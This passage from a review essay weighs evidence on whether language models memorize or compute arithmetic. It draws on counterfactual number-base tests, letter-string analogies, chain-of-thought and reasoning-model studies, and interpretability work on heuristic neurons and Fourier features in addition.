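Conversion also makes success in base 9 harder to interpret. A model could convert 57 and 36 from base 9 to 52 and 33 in base 10, recall from memory that 52 + 33 = 85, and convert the answer back. It would pass the base-9 test even if it had memorized every base-10 sum it used. Wu and colleagues warn that some of their tasks, such as logic puzzles in which they replaced a few words, allow a simple mapping back to the default condition. They don't include arithmetic in other bases among these tasks, because working in a new base requires understanding it. The conversions do require that understanding, but the model could still recall the base-10 sum from memory.

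### Whether a slow decline with length reveals memorization

Wu and colleagues offer one argument that GPT-4 memorized base-10 answers. When they told it to think step by step and gave it longer numbers to add, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They reason that harder problems should barely affect a model that has memorized the answers, but should lead to more mistakes if the model has to work them out.

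A slow decline could also come from a model that calculates accurately. Suppose a model has the same chance of an error in every column, and errors in different columns are independent. If its accuracy on two-digit sums is *A*₂, its accuracy on longer sums should be:

$$A_3 = A_2^{3/2} \qquad\qquad A_4 = A_2^{2}$$

A model that gets 98.2% of two-digit sums right would get 96.4% of four-digit sums right, a loss of about 2 points. A model that starts at 38.6% would fall to 14.9%, a loss of about 24 points. Both models compute in the same way, and the first loses less only because it makes fewer mistakes per column.

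The table compares this prediction with GPT-4's results. The two-digit scores differ from those in the previous section because the prompt included the step-by-step instruction. All figures are percentages.

| Base | 2 digits, actual | 3 digits, predicted | 3 digits, actual | 4 digits, predicted | 4 digits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 46.7 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
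| 10 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 87.1 | 96.4 | 83.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 42.5 | 24.2 | 31.9 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 63.7 | 33.2 | 54.8 | 9.1 |

In base 10, GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit sums was 13 points below the prediction. Its error rate rose about ninefold, from 1.8% on two-digit sums to 16.6% on four-digit sums, instead of roughly doubling as predicted. Longer base-10 sums are also more likely to involve a carry, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all of GPT-4's two-digit errors were on problems with a carry, the predicted accuracy on four-digit sums would still be about 95%.

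At four digits, accuracy in base 9 held up best against the prediction. Resistance to length is therefore not a sign of memorization, because that would mean GPT-4 had memorized base 9 more thoroughly than base 10, which is absurd. The close match in base 9 may also be partly luck, because the three-digit score was 8 points above the prediction. Accuracy in bases 11 and 16 fell much further than predicted, so the assumption of independent errors at a constant rate is wrong for most bases.

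If a model relies on stored answers, its accuracy should fall as the numbers get longer, because a text that contains most two-digit sums may contain hardly any four-digit ones, as Dalton found in OLMo's post-training data. The prediction that length won't matter holds only if the model has also memorized the long sums.

The extra errors on longer base-10 sums could mean that GPT-4 recalls two-digit sums and computes longer ones. They could equally mean that it computes every sum and makes more mistakes in longer calculations. The second explanation also accounts for the results in bases 11 and 16, where GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized many two-digit sums. The results by length don't show that GPT-4 memorized base-10 addition, but they don't rule out that it memorized two-digit sums.

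### A similar dispute about letter strings

Psychologists and computer scientists have had much the same argument about analogies. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one row of letters change and has to change another row in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types of these problems better than a group of undergraduates.

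Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested this result the way Wu and colleagues had tested addition. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3% of problems right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models got worse. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the generality of human analogy-making.

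They also adapted Wu and colleagues' comprehension check. GPT-4 named the next letter in the altered alphabets at least 99% of the time and the preceding letter at least 93% of the time, so it seems to have understood the new order.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) traces the drop to counting. Solving a problem in a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, and language models are poor at counting items precisely. GPT-4 got 21.7% of these problems right without code, and about as many as people did when it could write and run code. Written steps alone helped less. The version with code scored only 22.5% when instructed not to use it, so the improvement came from running code rather than from another difference between the versions.

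In a more direct test of counting, GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters in a shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart. The alphabets and the version of GPT-4 differed from those in Lewis and Mitchell's check, so the comparison is loose. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can identify the next letter yet be unable to measure a distance of two. Similarly, GPT-4 could give the number that follows 18 in base 9 yet be unable to add 7 and 6.

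In a worked example from the preprint of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave GPT-4 a shuffled alphabet, showed it q a h v changing to q a h m, and asked how k w b f would change. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet. The last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, so GPT-4 concluded that the rule was to move the last letter forward two places. It then wrote more code to apply the rule and correctly answered k w b t.

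GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step. It did use code in the problem it got right. This fits the counting explanation well, although there were only ten problems.

The published paper states that GPT-4 relied on code only to find the positions of letters, but in the preprint's example the code also carried out the change. GPT-4 still worked out the rule itself, which is the part that requires an analogy.

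Counting doesn't obviously explain every drop of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), used grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-4 got 81.0% right when the gap was in the bottom right corner, as in the original problems, but 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols barely lowered its score, from 81.0% to 79.2%. A model trained to continue text may be better at completing the end of a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle. That would be a real limitation in handling the format, but it needn't involve stored answers.

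This dispute is relevant to number bases because it shows that a large drop in performance can come from one weak component of a task. Webb and colleagues could test this because counting letters is separate from seeing the analogy. Addition is harder to divide because summing digits and carrying are the whole task. A model that could run code could convert the operands, add them and convert the result in a line or two, but its success would not be evidence of how it adds without code.

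A more informative aid would be a table of base-9 digit sums in the prompt, such as 7 + 6 = 14. GPT-4 would still have to line up the columns and carry. If it then made almost no mistakes, it would have a column procedure that works in base 9 and would have lacked only the digit sums. If it still failed, missing digit sums could not be the main problem.

Webb and colleagues also defend using code to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which people do when they reason by analogy. By that standard, converting a base-9 problem to base 10 is a sensible way to solve it. But they limit their conclusion to analogies and say that models may still depend on "approximate retrieval" in other areas, such as logical reasoning.

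### Whether people would do any better

Many adults given two seconds to add 57 and 36 in base 9 would probably say 93 or nothing. With a pencil and a few minutes, those who understand place value could get 104. Wu and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from linguistics, between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). They suggest that people have the competence to adapt to new conditions but may need enough time to show it. This is a hypothesis, and the study includes no human scores for addition in other bases.

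The same distinction could apply to a model. In a footnote that cites Andrew Lampinen, Wu and colleagues concede that their test may not give a model enough opportunity to show what it can do. People in experiments usually get time and practice. Before the test, Lewis and Mitchell's participants solved an easy practice problem and saw the solution. In the longer study, the researchers expected them to spend 20 to 30 minutes on 14 problems. The GPT models got no solved examples, and the researchers cut off each response as soon as the model closed the bracket around its answer.

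Wu and colleagues reply that they did give GPT-4 a form of practice, by putting up to sixteen worked examples in the prompt, and that a sizable gap remained. With this help, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. They are right that the gap remained, but the examples reduced it from about 60 points to 11.5, and in base 8 they eliminated it. Most of GPT-4's initial failure in base 9 was therefore not a fixed limit on what it could do.

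Some human results suggest that even general reasoners can do worse when a task they understand becomes both less familiar and more demanding. Webb and colleagues' participants did significantly worse when letters moved two places instead of one. In Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, people coped well with symbols on the simplest letter-string problems, but their accuracy dropped substantially when they also had to generalize the rule, for example by applying it to a longer row.

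Wu and colleagues add that replicating human intelligence need not be a main goal of language models, and that human behavior has little bearing on what they want from a model. That is reasonable for anyone who needs correct base-9 sums. The comparison with people matters more for explaining how the model produced its base-10 sums, because the adult who blurts out 93 hasn't memorized the answer to 57 + 36. They have learned a few dozen single-digit sums and a habit of carrying at ten, which works for any pair of base-10 numbers but gives the wrong answer to 57 + 36 in base 9.

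## What written steps and solved examples change

A language model can use a chain of thought to add in base 9, much as a person can use paper. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down a carry and use it later. A correct answer reached this way is evidence of a different ability than a correct answer given without written steps.

### One pass or many

A model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Suppose the problem is 48 + 75 in base 9, where the answer is 134. GPT-4 treats up to three digits as one token, so if it answers directly, it has to produce 134 in one pass. It must add both columns and handle both carries before it writes anything.

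With written steps, the model can spread the same work over dozens of passes:

1. 8 + 5 is thirteen, which is nine plus 4. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. 4 + 7 + 1 is twelve, which is nine plus 3. Write 3 and carry 1.
3. No columns remain, so the carried 1 goes in front, and the answer is 134.

Each line requires only a small calculation. When the model writes 134, all three digits are already in the text, so it only has to copy them in the right order.

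None of these steps requires knowing a base-9 sum. They use base-10 facts that a model could have memorized, such as that 8 + 5 is thirteen and that thirteen is four more than nine. A model whose internal arithmetic works only in base 10 could therefore write this solution if it can follow the rule about carrying at nine, but it could still fail completely when it has to answer directly.

In the frequency test, Razeghi and colleagues gave GPT-J solved examples that contained only questions and answers, so it answered directly. In the base test, the models that Wu and colleagues used could write out their work even without being told to.

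Dalton measured how much written steps help with ordinary base-10 addition. He tested three successive post-training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two, four and six digits. Only the last checkpoint was significantly more accurate with written steps than without, by 6.2 percentage points. He then gave each checkpoint steps written by another and asked for the final answer. Given the same steps, all three did about equally well, and all three did best with steps from the last checkpoint.

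The 6.2-point gain is a modest result. It covers only the 291 problems on which the last checkpoint finished both kinds of answer within 2,048 tokens, and it was not significantly larger than the first checkpoint's gain. But the exchange of steps shows why a network's correct final answer may reveal little about how well the network can add on its own.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The results for GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still the clearest comparison, across several bases, of answers given with and without an instruction to think step by step. The figures are percentages of correct two-digit additions:

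| Base | Without the step-by-step instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | −22.1 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | +15.2 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | −1.8 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | +18.1 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | +11.0 |

Asking for written steps raised accuracy in three of the four unfamiliar bases but lowered it by 22 points in base 8. With 1,000 problems per base, that drop is far too large to be due to chance. Average accuracy across the four bases rose only from 51.8% to 57.3%.

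Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for cases in which the instruction lowers accuracy, such as PaLM-2's additions in bases 10 and 16. The instruction may lead a model to treat the problem as harder than it is and make mistakes by overcomplicating it. Or the model may have memorized answers to particular problems without being able to derive them, in which case it would do worse when it has to write out a derivation.

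The second explanation would mean that GPT-4 had stored many of the 3,136 two-digit sums in base 8. This is possible, but the drop could also have occurred if GPT-4 had learned, through plenty of practice, to compute base-8 sums internally and was worse at describing the calculation than at doing it.

Writing out the steps also narrowed the gap between GPT-4's best and worst scores in the unfamiliar bases, from 59 points without the instruction to 35 with it. We would expect this if the written procedure relied less on practice in a particular base. It still relied on such practice to some extent, since GPT-4 scored much lower in base 9 than in base 16.

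### What sixteen examples supply

Wu and colleagues put sixteen solved additions in the prompt, each with its steps written out, which raised GPT-4's accuracy to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. The improvement leveled off as the number of examples approached sixteen, so the researchers doubt that more examples would have closed the remaining gap between base 10 and bases 9, 11 and 16.

These examples can't have supplied most of the digit sums that GPT-4 needed. Sixteen two-digit additions contain 32 columns, and base 9 has 81 ordered pairs of digits. If the digits were random, 32 columns would cover about half of those pairs, counting 7 + 6 and 6 + 7 as the same. A model that could add only the pairs it had seen would get both columns right in fewer than a third of problems. GPT-4 got 88.4% right, so it was clearly working out other digit sums for itself.

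The examples could have supplied a layout for the work and a reminder to carry at nine in every column. In base 8, GPT-4 seems to have lacked mostly this kind of help. It got 82.3% right before it saw any examples, so it could already add in base 8, and its weakness was in writing out solutions. In base 9 it could count but seldom add, so there is less reason to think the examples brought out a skill it already had.

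Solved examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so GPT-4 must already have had whatever ability it used. That ability may have been a general skill at imitating worked procedures, which would work equally well on a new procedure, rather than knowledge of base-9 addition. A useful test would be to show GPT-4 sixteen examples in base 8 and then ask for a sum in base 9. If it did nearly as well as with base-9 examples, that would suggest the examples mainly show it how to set out the work. If it carried at eight instead, that would suggest it was copying the examples too closely.

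Adding an example did not always help. In bases 11 and 16, GPT-4 did worse with one example than with none. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because these are the two bases that use letters as digits.

The improvement in base 9 does not show whether GPT-4 could add in that base in a single pass, because it wrote out its steps here too.

### Reasoning models on longer sums

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly released reasoning models on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10. Four were smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The others were two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

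Each model added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits, with 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. It made 32 separate attempts at each problem. The base-7 addition prompt listed the digits 0 to 6 and gave the rule to carry 1 when a column reaches 7, so a model didn't need to know the rule in advance. The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step.

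All eight models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts, including those with ten digits. Base-7 multiplication was much harder. On average, 40% of those problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Some of the results, all from the DeepSeek group, show how widely accuracy varied with length and number of attempts:

| Parameters | Base-7 task | Digits | Right on first attempt | Right at least once in 32 |
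|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Addition | 3 | 8% | 98% |
| 7 billion | Multiplication | 4 | 0% | 26% |
| 14 billion | Multiplication | 6 | 14% | 84% |
| 1.5 billion | Multiplication | 7 to 10 | 0% | 0% |

One more digit could sharply reduce accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved 94% of three-digit multiplications in base 7, but only 26% of four-digit ones. GPT-OSS-120B's results for short base-7 multiplications did not get steadily worse as the numbers got longer.

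The 8% in the first row looks like a complete failure to add in base 7. A model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would do slightly better, because about 14% of three-digit sums require no carry in base 7 and so have the same answer in both bases. This assumes that the operands were random and that the researchers, unlike Wu and colleagues, kept such problems in the test.

But the same model solved 98% of the problems when it had 32 attempts, and neither adding in base 10 nor guessing can explain that. The sum of two three-digit base-7 numbers has 587 possible values, so 32 different random guesses would include the right one about 5% of the time.

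If a model has the same probability *p* of solving each problem on each attempt, the share it solves at least once in *K* independent attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.08 and *K* = 32, this is 93%, close to the 98% that Liu and colleagues observed. The small model's first-attempt score is therefore consistent with a procedure that can solve nearly all the problems but usually makes an error at some step. For the 14-billion-parameter model's six-digit multiplications, the same formula predicts over 99%, but the model solved only 84%. Its chance of success must have varied between problems, and it must have almost never solved a few of them.

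A score based on repeated attempts measures what a model can sometimes do. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 32 attempts is correct, so the first-attempt score is closer to what the user would experience.

The models wrote an average of 7,391 tokens per attempt at base-7 multiplication, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition. These tasks differ in both operation and base, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder base 7 is. Liu and colleagues also stopped every attempt at 10,240 tokens, so some models may have failed the longest problems because they reached that limit.

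### How a model starts its chain of thought

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reused the addition prompt of Wu and colleagues on models from the same DeepSeek group. The models usually added numbers in an unfamiliar base without checking their work. When the researchers forced the chain of thought to begin with a word such as "Okay", the models tended to go back over their work, and accuracy rose by up to 60%.

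One of their examples is 66 + 50 in base 7, which equals 146. An 8-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that the left column, 6 + 5, is eleven, or one seven and four left over, and wrote 4 with a carry of 1. But it then answered 116, which is the sum of 66 and 50 in base 10.

When its chain of thought began with "Okay", the same model solved the problem twice. It first converted the numbers to base 10 as 48 and 35, added them to get 83, and converted the sum back to base 7 as 146. It then added the columns directly in base 7, got the same answer, and converted 146 to base 10 to confirm that it equals 83.

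The first response shows that a model's answer doesn't always follow from the steps it has written. The second shows that a correct solution can use more than one method. The model used both base-7 column addition and conversion to base 10 and back, which the previous section contrasted. A score of "correct" would not distinguish the two methods.

Beginning with "Okay" could also make answers worse. Nguyen and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the capital of Greece. It answered Athens when its chain of thought began with "The", but Thessaloniki after a long deliberation that began with "Okay". The question only required recalling a fact, and the extra steps led the model to the wrong answer. This fits the suggestion that written steps can hurt when a model has memorized the answer. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 had memorized base-8 sums, because written steps can also introduce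 mistakes into a calculation.

### GPT-5, GPT-4o and tasks that resemble addition

Two studies from 2025 include stronger models and unfamiliar bases, but neither measures how often those models add correctly. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* uses the arithmetic problems of Wu and colleagues as one of 11 datasets. It divides each problem into stages, such as identifying what has changed and working out the new result. On the last stage, GPT-5 scored 82.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4.

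The scores are F1 scores, which combine how much of a model's output is correct with how much of the correct output it includes, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-5 got 17% of its sums wrong. The researchers also gave the models the correct results of the earlier stages. Each score covers all the bases together, so a model that is perfect in base 8 and poor in base 9 could get the same score as one that is fairly good in both.

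In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested models on a different task. They wrote number puzzles in which unknown symbols stand for digits in some base, and the model has to infer the value of a new combination. They used every base from 4 to 19 except 10, once with letters as the symbols and once with random tokens. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved all 30 puzzles. GPT-4 missed two, and GPT-3.5 solved 14.

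These puzzles may not require the base at all. A typical one, in base 9, would look like this:

| Symbols | Value in ordinary base-10 numerals |
|---|---|
| A B | 46 |
| A C | 52 |
| D B | 37 |
| D C | ? |

Replacing B with C after A raises the value by 6. The same replacement after D must also raise the value by 6, so D C is 43. A solver can find this without working out that A is 5, that the base is 9, or that there is a base. The shortcut works in any base and uses only base-10 subtraction and addition.

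If all the puzzles followed this pattern, it is no surprise that the base made no difference to GPT-4o and o1-mini. Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted to know why models fail at puzzles about number words in real languages, so it was useful to rule out the base as the obstacle. But their result doesn't show whether either model could add 48 and 75 in base 9, which requires a carry in each column.

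None of these four studies reports how often a current frontier model adds correctly in an unfamiliar base when answering directly. The closest figures are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries in 2023. Newer models might do much better at answering directly, or their progress might come almost entirely from longer and more careful working.

### When the model can run code

Some systems let a model write a program, run it and read the result. In Python, the expression `int("48", 9) + int("75", 9)` interprets both numerals in base 9 and returns their sum in base 10, 112. The model then has to convert 112 back to base 9. Python has built-in functions for converting to bases 8 and 16 but not to bases 9 or 11, so the model would need to write a short loop.

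A model that can run code has to recognize which base the question uses and write a correct program. The computer does the adding and carrying, so the model's score in base 9 would measure its programming.

Letting a model run code would also undermine the operand-frequency test. A computer multiplies by 23 as reliably as by 24, so a model that runs a program for every problem would have almost no performance gap between common and rare operands. It could still have a large gap when it answers without code.

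Wu and colleagues asked models to write code that draws an object upside down or on its side. To prevent a similar shortcut, they prohibited functions such as `rotate`, which would have turned an ordinary drawing automatically. In an arithmetic test, researchers who want to know what the network can do by itself likewise have to turn off code execution and confirm that the model did not use it.

Someone who only needs correct sums can still use code. A program that adds two numbers in base 9 works for numbers of any length, whereas a model writing out a chain of thought can make a mistake in each column.

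### Judging a correct written solution

Suppose a model reliably adds ten-digit numbers in base 7 by writing out its steps, without code. There are about 59 quadrillion ordered pairs of such numbers, so it can't have stored the answers. If it also does well in bases 9 and 11 when only the base in the prompt changes, that is good evidence that it can carry out a general procedure in which the base is a setting, as long as we count the written text as part of the system that carries it out.

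Results with written steps are also the ones that matter for many practical uses. If a model reliably totals timesheets by writing out its work, the company using it has little reason to care whether the model could have given the total in one pass.

But when the same model answers 27 + 62 directly, it might be recalling a stored sum, applying partial rules or using a computation that works only in base 10. Success with written steps doesn't rule out any of these, because the written procedure needs only single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because the 8-billion-parameter model that answered 116 had already worked out the correct digits.

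To test the single-pass skill, researchers would have to ask for the number alone and check that the model wrote nothing before it. This is straightforward with an open model because they can see every token. A commercial reasoning model that hides its chain of thought may generate thousands of tokens of working before a short visible answer. Researchers would need a setting that turns this working off and would have to trust that it does.

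Even then, testing one unfamiliar base would not be enough to show a general skill. GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9, so whether a model appears to have that skill could depend on which base is tested.

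## What has been found inside models that do arithmetic

The frequency and base tests use only a model's answers. Researchers with access to the network can also record its internal values while it computes 27 + 62, change some of them and check whether the answer changes. Most of this work studies direct answers to short base-10 sums.

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's hidden state separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, when it fires, adds a fixed contribution to it. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state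 at the last position, so for "27 + 62 =" the hidden state at the equals sign must end up containing the answer.

### Patching one sum into another

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with its value from another input, to see whether that part causes the output. Suppose we want to know what the MLP in layer 20 does at the last position:

1. Run the model on 27 + 62 and save that MLP's output.
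2. Run the model on 14 + 31 and record the probabilities of 45, the right answer, and 89, the answer to the first sum.
3. Run 14 + 31 again, but replace the MLP's output with the saved one.
4. Compare the probabilities of 45 and 89 with those from step 2.

If 89 becomes more likely, the MLP's output carries information that distinguishes the two problems. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured the size of this effect as the average of two ratios. The first is the rise in the probability of 89 divided by its probability before the replacement. The second is the fall in the probability of 45 divided by its probability after the replacement. If the replacement raises the probability of 89 from 1% to 4% and lowers that of 45 from 60% to 30%, the two ratios are 3 and 1, and the effect is 2.

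### From the operands to the last position

Stolfo and colleagues applied this procedure to every MLP and attention block in GPT-J, the main model in the frequency test. The operands ranged from 1 to 300, and the prompt included two solved examples. Three places in the network had large effects: the first layer's MLP at the operands, where the model first processes each number; the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 at the last position; and the MLPs around layer 20, also at the last position.

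27 + 62 and 14 + 31 differ in both their operands and their result, so these effects don't show where the sum appears. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. A component that carries the operands should still have a large effect, while one that carries only the result should have almost none.

The attention blocks had similar effects in both experiments, but the effects of the late MLPs nearly vanished when the results matched. MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect when the results differed and 4.4% when they matched. Pythia, LLaMA and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic showed similar drops. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last position, where the late MLPs compute the result.

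GPT-J handles facts differently from arithmetic. Patching between factual questions that differed only in their subject, such as Paris or another city, had the largest effects in early layers at the subject itself. Late MLPs at the last position contributed only 4.2%. In layer 19, the 400 neurons most important for arithmetic overlapped with the 400 most important for facts no more than expected by chance.

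Patching results don't rule out that a model has stored the sums. A late MLP that looked up the sum of 27 and 62 in a table would produce the same results as one that added them. To tell these apart, researchers have to find out what the neurons respond to.

### The neurons behind a subtraction

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B, using prompts with operands from 0 to 300 and no solved examples. They began with the same kind of patching and found a similar route. Six attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, were enough for addition. One head copies the first operand to the last position, another copies the second operand, and a third copies the operator.

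To test whether they had found the important parts, the researchers replaced everything else with its average value across arithmetic prompts. The correct answer kept 96% of its normalized score, averaged over the four basic operations. They then patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance, for a total of about 3,200 per operation across the 16 later layers.

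For each of these neurons, the researchers drew a grid with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other, and colored each cell by how strongly the neuron fired. Many grids showed clear bands, stripes or blocks. The researchers also worked out which numbers each neuron's contribution favors as the next token. They sorted the patterns into five kinds:

| Kind of rule | The neuron fires when | Example |
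|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Results from 240 to 270, with 250 to 259 favored most |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | Results with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | In subtraction, a neuron that favors 0 |
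| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | In division, results of 4, 5 or 7 |

Some heuristic neurons directly raise the scores of matching answers. Others respond to just one operand, so they can't favor a particular result. These seem to pass information, such as "the first operand is below 50", to later layers.

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. For each pair, it listed the prompts the rule should cover and the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. It counted a match when the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

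### How several rules favor 158

No single rule identifies the answer to 226 − 68, but a few can do so together. Suppose three heuristic neurons fire, with these invented effects on the scores of four candidate answers:

| Rule | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Result from 130 to 160 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
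| Total | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The correct answer, 158, scores highest because it is the only number that all three rules boost. A transformer converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a 2-point lead makes 158 about seven times as likely as 148 or 168.

If we delete the first rule, 158 and 148 tie at 5 points. If we delete the last, 158 ties with all the other numbers from 150 to 160, including 155. Llama3-8B has many more rules than this example, so deleting one kind of rule should make its answers less reliable without always making them wrong.

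Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that implement one rule, repeating this for each rule in turn. Accuracy on problems the rule should cover fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting point of 95%. It fell less on other problems. They then chose neurons separately for each problem. Disabling neurons whose rules should apply to the problem reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number whose rules should not.

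The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had expected fewer. On those problems, the rules gave the correct answer somewhat less total support, because some neurons did not fire when they should have or contributed only weakly.

### Rules during training

To see whether a model stores answers first and develops rules later, Nikankin and colleagues studied checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristic neurons found in the final model appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the ones already present provided an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution to performance. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every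 stage, so they found no sign of a separate mechanism that the rules later replaced.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on sums with written steps. The model first learned to follow the procedure and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working them out. The researchers could not check what happened before training step 23,000, and training on different text can change this order.

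### Neither an algorithm nor a table

Nikankin and colleagues call their account a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no fixed order, unlike the steps of column addition. Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions in the range they tested right, so its rules cover most of those problems.

They reject plain storage because the neurons respond to broad patterns. A neuron that had stored 27 + 62 would respond only to that pair of operands, but these neurons each respond to hundreds or thousands of pairs. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 300, far too many for 3,200 neurons to store one sum each. A network could spread each stored sum over many neurons, but then we wouldn't expect so many neurons to fire on patterns as simple as "the result ends in 8".

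The evidence that these neurons matter is stronger than the evidence that the researchers' rules describe them accurately. The experiments show that the neurons are important and that each matters most for the problems its rule covers, but not that a model built from the written rules alone would give the right answers. With a 60% threshold, a neuron could match a rule and still miss more than a third of the problems it should cover. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose categories people find easy to recognize, which may not be the ones the network uses.

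### Size and remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for repeating patterns instead of separate rules. A Fourier feature is a component of the hidden state that represents a number by its position in a repeating cycle, whose length is called the period. With a period of 2, even numbers share one position and odd numbers another. With a period of 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position.

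Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new problems right. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. They argue that a model retrieving a stored answer would produce it at a particular layer instead of approaching it gradually.

In their main example, 15 + 93 = 108, some components favored numbers close to 108 and others favored every number with the right remainder. In layer 33, for instance, the MLP favored even numbers. Each preference resembles a wave with a peak at the correct answer, and the model adds the waves together. If all the waves have the same height, the one with period *T* gives a candidate answer *n* this score:

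$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(n - 108)}{T}\right)$$

With four waves, three candidates would score:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 109 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.99 |

The short waves easily rule out 109, but only the long wave can rule out 118, because 118 differs from 108 by a multiple of 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2-XL has several long waves of different heights and separates these numbers better than the equal weights suggest. Still, the example shows why such a model would tend to miss by exactly 10.

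To test the two roles, the researchers filtered out either the low-frequency components, with periods above about 10, or the high-frequency ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Components removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency (size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| High frequency (remainder) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The errors also matched the roles of the MLPs and attention. Removing the low-frequency components from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing the high-frequency components from attention caused errors of less than 6.

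GPT-2-XL is a less natural subject than Llama3-8B because Zhou and colleagues had trained it specifically on addition. They found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 after giving each model only four solved examples. GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10 in 93% of cases. The errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always multiples of 10, which is consistent with the same mechanism, but the researchers could not inspect either model.

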